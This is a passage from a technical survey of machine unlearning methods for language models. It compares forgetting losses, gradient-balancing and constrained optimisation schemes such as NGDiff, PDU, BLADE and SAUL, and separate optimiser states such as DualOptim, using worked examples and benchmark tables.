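Damping may avoid damage only by ending the forgetting early, and some evidence supports this. In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) measured extraction strength, which is 1 minus the smallest fraction of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. On TOFU, plain ascent brought extraction strength close to zero on both the forget and retain sets, whereas NPO left it well above zero on the forget set.

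To compare methods fairly, this group mixed each unlearned model's parameters with the original ones. They used as much of the unlearned model as they could while keeping extraction strength on the retain set close to its original value. For Llama-2-7B, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.78, down from 0.83. The remaining extraction strength on the forget set was:

| Forget set | Original model | Ascent | Gradient difference | Ascent with a KL retain term | NPO |
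|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

After tuning, gradient difference removed more than NPO on two of the three splits, but on the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO removed more on all three. A forget loss can therefore give a useful result without a floor if the developer weights the retain loss well and limits how far the model moves.

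Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested different forgetting terms inside BLADE, a system that also constrains the retain loss. In single runs on the Harry Potter books, verbatim recall was still 0.997 with NPO. Ascent eliminated nearly all recall but reduced retained knowledge to 0.06. Clamped entropy also eliminated recall, but left retained knowledge at 0.66. These runs support the objection to NPO but not to every loss that stops pushing, because clamped entropy also stops, at a level the developer sets. NPO's weight depends on how much the answer's probability has changed, which may be a poor indicator of whether the model can still produce the answer.

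Whether NPO stops too soon also depends on the goal. The probability it leaves on the forget data may be right for a privacy request but a serious failure for hazardous knowledge.

### Measuring each step with gradients

Final scores do not reveal when a method did its damage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues proposed the G-effect, which compares the gradient of the forgetting term G with the gradient of the ordinary loss L on some data D:

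G-effect = ∇L(D) · ∇G

A small step on G changes L(D) by −η times the G-effect, so a negative G-effect means the loss on D rises. A good forgetting term has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and one of zero or above on the retain set.

In runs of about 60 steps with Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% split, the G-effect under gradient ascent fell to about −350,000 on the forget set, and its values on the retain set were similar. Most of the damage happened between steps 20 and 40 and affected the first third of the layers most. NPO's values were much smaller in magnitude on both sets, which means it damaged the retain set less but also forgot less. Its weights favoured examples that did little harm to the retain set, but many of these also contributed little to forgetting. Training on "I don't know" answers raised the loss on the original answers only early in the run, and later steps sometimes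 lowered it again.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute excessive forgetting to a factor of 1/p in the ascent gradient, since ∇log p = ∇p/p. But ∇p contains a factor of p(1 − p), which 1/p reduces to 1 − p. This is the steady push on a token's score described earlier, and it does not grow without bound as p falls. Multiplying by p^α makes the push shrink as p falls, as it would have without the factor of 1/p.

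The G-effect is a first-order estimate, so it ignores curvature and is reliable only for small steps. It also uses raw gradients, whereas the experiments trained with AdamW, which rescales every parameter's step. Still, the final results broadly agree with it. With a KL retain term on the 5% split, Llama-2-7B's scores were:

| Method | Extraction strength, retain set | Extraction strength, forget set | Utility |
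|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Ascent weighted by p^α | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| NPO with a weight for each token | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The two methods that weight each token preserved much more knowledge of the retain set than NPO did, and removed more knowledge of the forget set. But every method's forget quality was below 0.0001, so none of them matched the retrained model.

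### Why a floor does not protect retained performance

Lowering the forget loss G can greatly increase the retain loss R, even if G has a floor. If every training step lowers R + ρG, R can rise by at most ρ times the total fall in G. NPO starts at (2/β) log 2, which is 1.39 for β = 1 and 13.9 for β = 0.1, and its floor is zero. With ρ = 1 and β = 1, this bound allows R to rise by 1.39, which would multiply perplexity by four. With β = 0.1, it allows a rise of 13.9, which is more than the loss of 10.4 from guessing uniformly among 32,000 tokens. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require ρ to be no more than 0.07 for β = 1 or 0.007 for β = 0.1.

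Even this bound covers only the examples in the retain set, not abilities that those examples fail to represent, and it disappears if the developer trains on G alone. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues computed the G-effect without a retain term, they found some harm to the retain set under every objective they examined.

Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, found that NPO reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11 on TOFU's 5% split. They then used ChatGPT-4 to pick out the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those words. Utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the general words in the same answers also rose, even though NPO was no longer applied to them. Adding an ordinary loss on the general words kept their loss low and slowed the decline in utility, but did not prevent it.

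Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can make a word less likely by raising the scores of all the others. Their proposed loss therefore acts on the word's score instead of its probability. However, lowering every score by the same amount satisfies this loss without changing any prediction. In their experiments, combining the loss with training on general words still kept most of the model's utility at a forget quality similar to NPO's.

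Training therefore needs a separate way to protect retained performance, whatever the lower bound on the forgetting loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared ways to do this alongside NPO. An ordinary retain loss and a KL divergence from the original model's predictions both helped preserve performance on the retain set, and the KL divergence helped more.

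## Combining and constraining the two gradients

Individual forgetting steps can harm the retain set even when the forgetting loss has a floor. Whether they do depends on how the gradients of the retain loss R and the forget loss F combine. The gradients conflict when a step that improves one objective makes the other worse. To first order, ascent on F raises R whenever ∇R·∇F is positive. One gradient dominates when it is so much larger than the other that the smaller one barely affects the combined step. Under ascent, the forget gradient often dominates because it stays large while the retain gradient is close to zero.

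In *MUNBa*, Wu and Harandi measured both problems while an image classifier unlearned random CIFAR-10 images. The two gradients often conflicted, and one often dominated the other. Even with a weight of 0.1 on the forget term, the combined step frequently pointed in a direction that would raise the loss on the retain set.

### Removing the harmful part of the step

The most direct remedy for conflict is projection, which subtracts from the forget step its component along the retain gradient:

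∇F − (∇F·∇R / ‖∇R‖²) ∇R

The projected step is at right angles to ∇R, so to first order it leaves R unchanged. If ∇R = (1, 0) and ∇F = (0.8, 0.6), plain ascent raises R at a rate of 0.8 and F at a rate of 1. The projected step is (0, 0.6), which doesn't change R and raises F at a rate of 0.36. In general, projection multiplies the rate at which F rises by 1 − κ², where κ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. If ∇F = (0.99, 0.14), only about 2% of that rate remains.

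In Bu and colleagues' formulation, PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one model on several tasks, adds ordinary descent on R to the projected step. The added descent can cancel the forgetting. For example, with ∇F = (0.8, 0.6), the projected step raises F at a rate of 0.36, but descent on R lowers F at a rate of 0.8, so the model relearns the forget set.

Projection protects R only to first order, because it cancels the effect of R's slope but ignores its curvature. Suppose R has a curvature of 20 along the second parameter and η = 0.1. The projected step (0, 0.6), scaled by η, then raises R by 0.036, which equals the first-order rise in F. Halving the learning rate quarters the rise in R per step but only halves the rise in F, so smaller steps raise R less for the same rise in F.

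A well-trained model often starts near a minimum of R, where ∇R is small and mostly batch noise. Projection then removes an almost random direction, and curvature causes nearly all the damage.

The projection also accounts only for the retain examples in the batch. If the batch contains an example with gradient (1, 0) but not one with gradient (0, 1), the step (0, 0.6) raises the second example's loss at a rate of 0.6. Including both examples protects only their average loss. Projecting against the average gradient (0.5, 0.5) leaves the step (0.1, −0.1), which still raises the first example's loss while lowering the second's. AdamW can weaken the protection further because it rescales each parameter's update separately, so the step may no longer be at right angles to ∇R.

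### Giving both gradients the same length

Normalised gradient difference (NGDiff), which Bu and colleagues proposed, deals with dominance by dividing each gradient by its length:

θ ← θ − η(∇R/‖∇R‖ − ∇F/‖∇F‖)

Apart from the overall step size, this is gradient difference with the weight ρ reset to ‖∇R‖/‖∇F‖ at every step. To first order, R falls at rate ‖∇R‖(1 − κ) and F rises at rate ‖∇F‖(1 − κ), so both objectives improve unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction. As with projection, the guarantee holds only for small steps and the sampled data.

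NGDiff also sets its learning rate automatically. Every ten steps, it measures R a short distance forwards and backwards along the proposed direction, fits a parabola through those two values and the current one, and uses the step size at the parabola's minimum as the learning rate. Suppose R is 1.00 now, 0.98 after a step of 0.1 forwards and 1.03 after the same step backwards. The parabola has a slope of −0.25 at the current point and a curvature of 1, so the new learning rate is 0.25.

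This scheduler can also stop the run, even though the objective has no lower bound and normalised gradients do not shrink during training. The learning rate it chooses approaches zero when no step in that direction would lower R, whether or not the model has forgotten enough.

On TOFU's 10% split, NGDiff adapted to different models much better than a fixed weight did. The table gives ROUGE scores measured against reference answers.

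| Method | Llama-2-7B, forget set | Llama-2-7B, retain set | Mistral-7B, forget set | Mistral-7B, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gradient difference, ρ = 1 | 0.011 | 0.324 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| NPO | 0.709 | 0.682 | 0.385 | 0.341 |
| NGDiff | 0.002 | 0.724 | 0.009 | 0.996 |

With the same weight, gradient difference badly damaged Llama but barely changed Mistral. NGDiff was less successful on Falcon-1B, where its retain score was 0.428, compared with 0.521 for a simpler method that divides each loss by its own value.

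The automatic learning-rate scheduler accounts for part of NGDiff's gain. On Phi-1.5, it raised NGDiff's retain score to 0.75, from 0.61 with a hand-tuned learning rate. But it reduced gradient difference's retain score from 0.31 to 0.03, so it does not make an unbalanced update direction safe.

### Bargaining over the direction

Wu and Harandi treat forgetting and retention as two players who must agree on one step. Each player's payoff is the rate at which the step improves its objective. Nash's solution to such bargaining problems maximises the product of the payoffs, which for a step d means maximising

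log(−∇R·d) + log(∇F·d)

over all steps up to a fixed length. A step that gives one player almost nothing scores very badly, however much the other gains.

Solving their equations for the weights gives

1 / (‖∇R‖√(1 − κ)) for the retain gradient

1 / (‖∇F‖√(1 − κ)) for the forget gradient

The direction is therefore the same as NGDiff's, and the methods differ only in step length. NGDiff takes shorter steps as the conflict grows, whereas the bargaining step always has length √2 before multiplication by the learning rate. The closed-form forget weight printed in the MUNBa paper does not generally satisfy the bargaining equations, so the paper's experiments may have used a somewhat different direction.

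The next table compares how fast each step changes R and F. In both cases ∇R = (1, 0) and κ = 0.8, but the forget gradient is ten times as long in the second.

| Step | R and F, with ∇F = (0.8, 0.6) | R and F, with ∇F = (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, ρ = 1 | −0.2, +0.2 | +7, +92 |
| Projected forget step alone | 0, +0.36 | 0, +36 |
| Projected forget step plus descent on R | −1, −0.44 | −1, +28 |
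| NGDiff | −0.2, +0.2 | −0.2, +2 |
| Nash bargaining | −0.45, +0.45 | −0.45, +4.5 |

Wu and Harandi prove that neither loss rises if the learning rate is small enough, and that training converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves both objectives to first order. The convergence proof requires the forgetting loss to be bounded below, which excludes plain gradient ascent. It also requires the learning rate to shrink as the gradients approach opposite directions, but the published algorithm uses a fixed rate. When the gradients are exactly opposed, no step improves both objectives to first order, so the method adds noise to the shorter gradient to obtain an update.

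When a classifier had to forget 10% of its CIFAR-10 training images, MUNBa's results differed from a retrained model's by an average of 0.97 percentage points across four scores. These were accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and the result of a membership inference attack. The average gap was 1.24 points for SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, and 3.44 for plain ascent. When the task was to forget 10% of the people in a face-recognition dataset, the gap was 0.10 for MUNBa and 0.60 for SalUn.

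### Testing the forget step after a retain step

NGDiff and MUNBa choose the best compromise at the model's current position. Look-ahead alignment instead tries to move the model to places where the gradients conflict less. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, call their version LUR. With G as the forgetting loss to be minimised, it minimises

R(θ) + G(θ − a∇R(θ))

The second term measures forgetting after a trial retain step of size a. For small a, the objective is approximately

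R + G − a∇R·∇G

The last term rewards positions where descent on R also lowers G. The method never computes this term separately, but the gradient through the trial step includes it. Patel and Qiu prove this approximation for smooth losses but do not prove that each update improves both objectives, so the guarantee is weaker than NGDiff's.

In the earlier example with R = ½θ², F = ¼(θ − 1)² and G = −F, setting ρ = 1 and taking a trial step of a = 0.1 moves the minimum from θ = −1 to −0.76, closer to the retrained model at 0. This trial step also raises the limit on ρ from 2 to about 2.47. With a = 1, the trial step undoes every change to θ, so the forgetting term has no effect.

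On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two gradients stayed better aligned under LUR than under the usual sum of losses. When the model had to forget 10% of CIFAR-10, LUR's average gap from retraining was 0.89 points, compared with 2.15 for SalUn. At 50%, SalUn had the smaller gap, at 2.18 points compared with LUR's 2.62. LUR's 0.89 is not reliably better than MUNBa's 0.97, because the two papers report very different gaps for SalUn on the same 10% task.

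### Limiting the retain loss

All these methods decide how to compromise, but none lets the developer specify how much damage is acceptable. A constraint does:

minimise G(θ) subject to R(θ) ≤ ε

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) sets ε slightly above the original model's retain loss. If that loss is 0.20 and the developer allows a 50% increase, ε is 0.30.

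The usual way to solve such a problem is to form the Lagrangian

G(θ) + λ(R(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ is the weight on the retain loss, equivalent to 1/ρ in gradient difference. A primal-dual method trains θ and λ together by repeating three steps:

1. Measure G and R on fresh batches.
2. Update the model: θ ← θ − η(∇G + λ∇R).
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(R − ε)), where η_λ is its learning rate.

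With ε at 0.30 and η_λ at 1, λ rises by 0.10 if R is 0.40, and the next step protects the retain set more strongly. If R is 0.25, λ falls by 0.05. If R stays below ε for long enough, λ reaches zero and the model stops training on R until R exceeds ε again.

In the quadratic example with G = −F and ε = 0.5, the solution is θ = −1 and λ = 1. Gradient difference with ρ = 1 reaches the same model, but here the developer chose the acceptable retain loss and training determined the weight.

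The multiplier λ can make training oscillate because it accumulates past violations. When R first exceeds ε, λ is still low. By the time R returns to ε, λ has reached its peak, so it pushes R well below ε. Then λ falls, forgetting dominates again and R rises. This is the same circling described earlier for two opposed players, with λ as the second player.

Curvature damps the oscillation. Near the solution of the quadratic example, with equal learning rates for θ and λ, one cycle takes about 6.5 units of time and the next is about a fifth as large. With less curvature the oscillation lasts longer, and batch noise can keep restarting it.

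### Primal-dual unlearning

The method of Entesari and colleagues, PDU, first trains with a fixed λ and then starts updating it. Its forgetting loss acts on the scores z directly:

(max z − mean z)², averaged over the tokens in the forget answers

This loss is zero only when every token has the same score. It also limits the model's confidence. If the highest score is at most 1 above the mean and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, no token can have a probability above about 0.00009. If the highest score is at most 10 above the mean, the limit is 0.41.

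At a gap of 1, the new loss has a gradient of about 2 with respect to the top score, while cross-entropy with a uniform target has a gradient of only about 0.00005 if all the other scores are equal. The new loss therefore keeps flattening predictions that are already very uncertain, which speeds convergence but may also disturb the model more than forgetting requires.

Entesari and colleagues show that solving the Lagrangian problem also solves the constrained one if both losses are convex functions of the model's predictions and some model's retain loss is strictly below the limit ε. The original model meets the second condition whenever ε is set above its own retain loss. However, neural-network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the proof does not cover the actual training run. The final model can also exceed ε on the whole retain set, because training checks the limit on small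 batches.

On TOFU's 10% split, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached a utility of 0.725 and a forgetting score of 0.960 under PDU. The retrained model scored 0.649 and 0.693, so PDU suppressed the answers much more than retraining did. A language model judge rated PDU's fluency at 7.7 out of 10, compared with 9.8 for the retrained model. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower fluency to incoherent replies to the forget questions.

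The results on MUSE's news articles were less favourable. With Llama-2-7B, PDU reduced memorisation of the forget set the most, to 0.290, but its score on retained knowledge, 0.397, was the lowest of the methods compared. With the 13-billion-parameter model, gradient difference did slightly better than PDU on both measures. Limiting the training loss therefore does not necessarily protect the knowledge a benchmark tests.

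### Damping the multiplier

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the current violation. For the limit R ≤ ε, it changes the weight on ∇R in the model's update from λ to

max(0, λ + μ(R − ε))

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight now responds immediately to a violation, without waiting for λ to accumulate, and weakens as soon as R starts to recover. In the quadratic example, μ = 1.5 removes the oscillation near the solution entirely.

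BLADE, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues published in August 2026, uses a variant of this idea and repairs the retain set before each forgetting step. It trains only LoRA matrices, repeating the following steps:

1. Take three fast descent steps on the retain loss. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure the retain loss on a fresh batch.
3. Take one slower step on clamped entropy + λ(R − ε) + (μ/2)max(0, R − ε)².
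4. If R is above ε, raise λ by μ(R − ε). Otherwise, lower it by 0.1μ(ε − R).

With BLADE's setting of μ = 0.1, exceeding the limit by 0.2 raises λ by 0.02, while being 0.2 below it lowers λ by only 0.002. Reversing that increase therefore takes ten steps at 0.2 below the limit. λ does decline slowly, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call this a permanent ratchet.

This asymmetry makes the effective limit stricter than ε. If R is above and below ε equally often and by equal amounts across random batches, λ keeps rising. λ stabilises only when R is usually well below ε.

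ε also varies by benchmark. On MUSE it is 3.2 times the average retain loss measured over an initial inner loop, so the retain loss can rise well above that average. On TOFU it is 0.85 times the average, so the model must improve on the retain set to satisfy the constraint.

### BLADE's results

The scores below compare BLADE and PDU on TOFU and MUSE. Each score is the harmonic mean of two measures of forgetting and either utility (for TOFU) or retained knowledge (for MUSE).

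| Test | BLADE | PDU | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1 billion parameters, 1% split | 0.808 | 0.690 | 0.655 |
| TOFU, 1 billion, 5% | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.676 |
| TOFU, 1 billion, 10% | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.677 |
| TOFU, 3 billion, 1% | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.656 |
| TOFU, 3 billion, 5% | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.698 |
| TOFU, 3 billion, 10% | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.698 |
| MUSE Books | 0.818 | 0.600 | 0.739 |
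| MUSE News | 0.544 | 0.577 | 0.660 |

PDU led narrowly on the two larger splits with the larger model, although its lead on the 5% split was smaller than the variation between random seeds. A language-model judge preferred BLADE on both. The composite score always rises with further suppression, so a score above the retrained model's does not mean a closer match to that model.

The methods differed more clearly under repeated requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested four successive unlearning requests on MUSE News and, separately, forget sets up to four times as large. BLADE's score stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 throughout, while PDU's fell from 0.58 to 0.02 by the second request, and to 0.005 on the largest forget set. They ran these tests only on BLADE and PDU, so the results don't show how other methods would perform.

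PDU's training curves showed recurring oscillations in the retain loss, whereas BLADE's typically had one spike followed by a smooth decline. This difference has been attributed to BLADE's bounded loss, small trainable matrices and slowly falling multiplier. The pattern agrees with the theory of damping, but the methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of damping.

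Removing one component at a time gives more direct evidence, although each variant ran with only one seed on MUSE Books:

| Version of BLADE | Composite score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.823 | 0.658 |
| No inner loop | 0.819 | 0.631 |
| Training all weights instead of LoRA matrices | 0.459 | 0.306 |
| No constraint | 0.233 | 0.092 |
| PDU's forgetting loss | 0.000 | 0.000 |

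The constraint mattered far more than the inner loop. Even with the constraint in place, PDU's forgetting loss destroyed the model, so the loss and the rule for updating the multiplier need to be compatible. The penalty also needs tuning. BLADE was stable across most settings, but its utility collapsed on MUSE Books with μ = 0.5.

The extra retain steps take time. BLADE took 12.8 minutes to unlearn TOFU's 10% split from the smaller model, compared with 2.0 minutes for PDU. However, BLADE used less memory (12.2 gigabytes compared with 20.9) because it trains only the added matrices.

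### Limiting the forgetting instead

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, exchange the objective and the constraint:

minimise R(θ) subject to F(θ) ≥ α

The threshold α defines how much forgetting is enough. In this method, published in August 2026, the multiplier follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(α − F))

λ rises while F is below the threshold and falls once F is above it. If λ reaches zero, SAUL skips the forgetting step and trains only on the retain set.

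This arrangement restores the floor that plain gradient difference lacks. For a fixed λ, the augmented objective is

R + (max(0, λ + μ(α − F))² − λ²) / 2μ

Since R cannot be negative, this cannot fall below −λ²/2μ, however large F becomes. A limit on R alone restores no such floor.

Forgetting continues after F reaches α until λ falls to zero. In the MUSE Books experiment, λ started at 1 and changed at each step by 0.0003 times the gap between F and α. If F stayed 10 above α, turning forgetting off would take about 333 steps. SAUL also gives the forget gradient its own AdamW state, which largely cancels the effect of gradual changes in λ, so λ mainly turns forgetting on or off rather than adjusting its strength.

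SAUL evaluates both losses at slightly altered weights. It lowers the retain loss R at a nearby point where R is especially high, and raises the forget loss F at a nearby point where F is especially low. The aim is for both the retained ability and the forgetting to survive small changes to the model.

Choi and colleagues tested SAUL on TOFU's 1% split with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They tuned most methods to reduce ROUGE on the forget set to about 0.03, then used GPT-5.1 to judge answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts. The scores are harmonic means of the percentages of correct answers.

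| Method | Score without the forgetting constraint | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AdamW states only | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Sharp Min–Max, which also perturbs the weights | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| A method designed to resist relearning | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The constraint helped every method. Without it, SAUL's weight perturbations gave a worse result than the 61.2 obtained with neither component. Most of SAUL's gain therefore came from combining the perturbations with the constraint.

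Meeting the ROUGE target of 0.03 requires far more suppression than retraining, which leaves a model of this size at about 0.4. Choi and colleagues exclude a rival method, BLUR, from their ranking because its ROUGE of 0.28 exceeds the target, although it scored 71.4 on the other questions. A stronger reason to exclude BLUR is that GPT-5.1 judged 36% of its answers to the forget questions correct.

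SAUL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. On WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, SAUL and BLUR both scored near chance. Their MMLU scores were 0.542 and 0.540, down from 0.581 before unlearning. On MUSE Books, both scored about 48 on knowledge not targeted for unlearning, compared with 66.9 for the original model.

### Which objective belongs in the inner loop

BLUR is a bilevel method. In a bilevel problem, an inner objective has priority over an outer one, so the solution is the model that does best on the outer objective among all those that minimise the inner one.

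BLUR and OFMU, both proposed in 2025, make forgetting the inner problem. As Choi and colleagues describe them, BLUR first pursues forgetting and then preserves the retain set, while OFMU maximises the forget loss under a penalty based on gradient similarity and then restores utility. BLADE and LUR make retention the inner problem instead.

The order makes no difference if some model minimises both objectives. Otherwise, it determines which one is compromised. In the quadratic example, suppose forgetting is complete once F reaches 1. With forgetting as the inner objective, the solution is θ = −1, where F is 1 and the retain loss is 0.5. With retention as the inner objective, the only permitted model is θ = 0, where F is 0.25. BLADE can forget anything in such a case only because its three inner steps do not fully minimise the retain loss. How much it forgets depends more on the limit ε than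 on the formal bilevel problem.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues put forgetting in the outer loop and retention in the inner loop. The inner loop runs several steps for every outer step, so with the order reversed, several forgetting steps could damage performance on the retain set before any retention step runs. They argue that a single outer step cannot reliably repair that damage.

Swapping BLADE's loops, so that forgetting ran in the inner loop, caused a different failure. The composite score on MUSE Books fell from 0.823 to 0.506, but retained knowledge barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.651. The model still reproduced much of the forget text, with a verbatim score of 0.643 compared with zero for the complete method. Repeated constraint violations had driven the multiplier λ so high that the retain term blocked forgetting. This is evidence against combining inner forgetting with BLADE's multiplier,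 but it is less informative about BLUR, which handles conflicts by projection.

BLUR's results in the same study were uneven. On the 10% TOFU split with the smaller model, its average utility was 0.089 and varied widely between seeds, whereas BLADE's was 0.593. On MUSE Books, BLUR scored 0.742, slightly above the retrained model but below BLADE's 0.818. The inner retain steps mattered more on MUSE News than on MUSE Books. Three steps did better than zero steps at all eight settings of the retain limit, and six steps did not improve results further.

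## Alternating updates and separate optimiser memory

Many methods alternate between a step that raises the forget loss F and one or more steps that lower the retain loss R, instead of adding the two gradients together. With small plain gradient steps, this gives almost the same result as one combined step. The results can differ more with momentum or AdamW, because both keep averages of past gradients. If the two objectives share those averages, each objective's gradients also affect the other's steps.

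### Taking turns with plain steps

One forget step followed by one retain step gives

θ₁ = θ + ηρ∇F(θ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇R(θ₁)

The retain gradient comes from the new point θ₁, so for small η

θ₂ ≈ θ − η(∇R − ρ∇F) − η²ρH_R∇F

where H_R is the Hessian of R. Without the last term, this is one ordinary step on R − ρF. If the retain step comes first, the last term is −η²ρH_F∇R instead. Swapping the order therefore changes the result by only

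η²ρ(H_R∇F − H_F∇R)

up to sign. *Commutator Memory* (2026) derives the same gap for any two losses. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured the gap in trained models and found it within 1% of the formula for learning rates up to 0.01, although the formula covers only one pair of steps.

In the earlier example with R = ½θ² and F = ¼(θ − 1)², the combined objective with ρ = 1 has its minimum at θ = −1. Alternating steps with η = 0.1 eventually move θ back and forth between −0.82 and −0.91. With η = 0.01, θ moves between −0.98 and −0.99. Alternating also does little to stop θ from diverging. With η = 0.1, the value of ρ at which divergence starts rises only from 2 to 2.22.

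### What a shared memory mixes

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a decaying sum of past gradients, m. If both objectives share one sum, the updates are

forget step: m ← αm − ρ∇F, then θ ← θ − ηm

retain step: m ← αm + ∇R, then θ ← θ − ηm

With separate memories, the forget step reads and changes only its own sum, m_F, and the retain step does the same with m_R. The two objectives then share only the parameters θ.

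Suppose one parameter has a constant retain gradient of 1 and a constant forget term −ρ∇F of −2, with α = 0.9 and η = 0.1. Two turns each give:

| Step | Shared m | Change in θ | Separate m_F or m_R | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | −2 | +0.20 | −2 | +0.20 |
| Retain | −0.8 | +0.08 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Forget | −2.72 | +0.27 | −3.8 | +0.38 |
| Retain | −1.45 | +0.14 | 1.9 | −0.19 |

With a shared memory, both retain steps move the parameter in the forgetting direction. But in the long run, θ rises by 1.0 per pair of steps under either scheme, because each gradient eventually moves θ by the same total amount. The memory only affects when that movement happens.

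AdamW removes this equivalence because it divides m by √v, where v is the running average of squared gradients. Suppose the retain gradient has been steady at 0.1, the next forget step has a gradient of −2, and the averages decay by factors of 0.9 and 0.95 per step. With shared averages, the forget step raises the parameter by 0.24η, and the next seven retain steps keep raising it. The forget step's large squared gradient also decays slowly from v, so even the fiftieth retain step is about 62% of its normal size. With separate averages, every retain step lowers the parameter by the full η.

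### DualOptim

In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) proposed separate optimiser memories for the forget and retain steps. For image classifiers, they usually used Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for the forget steps and the optimiser from the original training for the retain steps. They chose Adam because forget gradients were much larger than retain gradients and varied more between forget sets.

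They tested the idea by making a ResNet-18 forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10 with SFRon, an existing method that alternates between the two objectives. The gap below is the average difference from a retrained model across the four scores used in MUNBa's tests. The spread is the average standard deviation over five random forget sets.

| Optimisers | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Shared SGD with momentum | 0.51 | 2.33 |
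| Separate SGD for each objective | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Shared Adam | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Separate Adam for each objective | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam for forgetting, SGD for retaining | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Separation hardly helped with SGD but greatly improved results with Adam, which fits the arithmetic above. Separating only one of Adam's two averages didn't help, and the gap stayed above 1.5 and the spread above 1.3. DualOptim also reduced the gap from 2.33 to 0.88 for SCRUB and from 3.47 to 0.93 for SalUn. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it made SFRon more consistent but widened its gap from 0.69 to 0.83.

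Zhong and colleagues prove that, under plain momentum with the same α, the largest possible variance of the parameters is no greater with separate memories than with a shared one. The theorem assumes smooth losses, random batch noise of limited size, and uncorrelated forget and retain gradients. For example, after one forget step and one retain step with α = 0.9, a shared memory has applied the first forget gradient 1.9 times, while separate memories have applied it once. Noise in that gradient therefore contributes 3.61 times as much variance with a shared memory.

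The theorem explains little of the measured stability. It compares upper bounds, not the variances themselves, and it covers plain momentum, where separating the optimiser memory barely helped. The bounds also grow with α, yet raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 in shared SGD reduced the spread from 2.33 to 0.53 and widened the gap to 1.12. The proof does not require the objectives to conflict, so the same conclusion would hold for two unrelated tasks.

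In language models, part of the benefit comes from alternating the updates, even with a shared optimiser state. With Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 10% split, a method that teaches the model to reply "I don't know" scored 0.531 when it added the gradients, 0.560 when it alternated updates with a shared optimiser state, and 0.581 with DualOptim. The score averages forgetting and utility. All of DualOptim's gain came from stronger forgetting, while utility fell slightly, from 0.461 to 0.442.

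### DualOptim+

The two objectives do not always conflict, and separate memories discard whatever their gradients have in common. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, report that DualOptim improved language models only marginally. They measured a similarity near zero between its two memories, and concluded that the gradients conflict only some of the time. Their replacement has a base state B, which both objectives update, and a delta state Δ for each objective:

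Δ ← βΔ + (1 − β)(g − B)

step along B + Δ

B ← βB + (1 − β)g

Here g is the current objective's gradient and β is the decay factor. The paper handles AdamW's average of squared gradients the same way, and corrects the averages for starting at zero.

Zhong and colleagues prove that if each objective's average gradient is constant, B converges to a mixture of the two averages and each Δ to a multiple of their difference. They infer that DualOptim+ acts like a shared memory when the gradients agree and like separate memories when they oppose each other. But when the objectives alternate every step, the same formulas imply that B + Δ converges to each objective's own average gradient, as separate memories do. DualOptim+ therefore differs from DualOptim only in how it handles noise and changing gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover.

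The clearest gains came from making Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people by maximising its entropy on questions about them. All the methods scored about 98 out of 100 on forgetting, but they preserved very different amounts of other knowledge:

| Method | Knowledge of other people | Average of five general tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.5 | 56.9 | 76.1 |
| Gradients added together | 24.5 | 44.8 | 62.3 |
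| Alternating, shared state | 35.2 | 48.0 | 63.7 |
| DualOptim | 37.5 | 41.7 | 37.1 |
| DualOptim+ | 48.4 | 51.4 | 73.4 |

Full separation did worse than plain alternation on the general tests, mainly because it scored lower on mathematics. Plain alternation also beat DualOptim+ in some settings. When the model learned to refuse questions about the same people, plain alternation had a slightly better overall score, 53.5 compared with 52.9. Plain alternation also did better when Llama-2-7B unlearned TOFU's 1% split with DPO, at 72.4 compared with 70.1.

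The comparison with added gradients is uneven. On TOFU, every method ran for 300 steps, but the alternating methods took five retain steps for each forget step, so they made 50 forgetting updates. With the forgetting weight lowered to 0.1, the added-gradient version reached a utility of 43 on Phi-1.5, still below the figure of about 50 for alternation.

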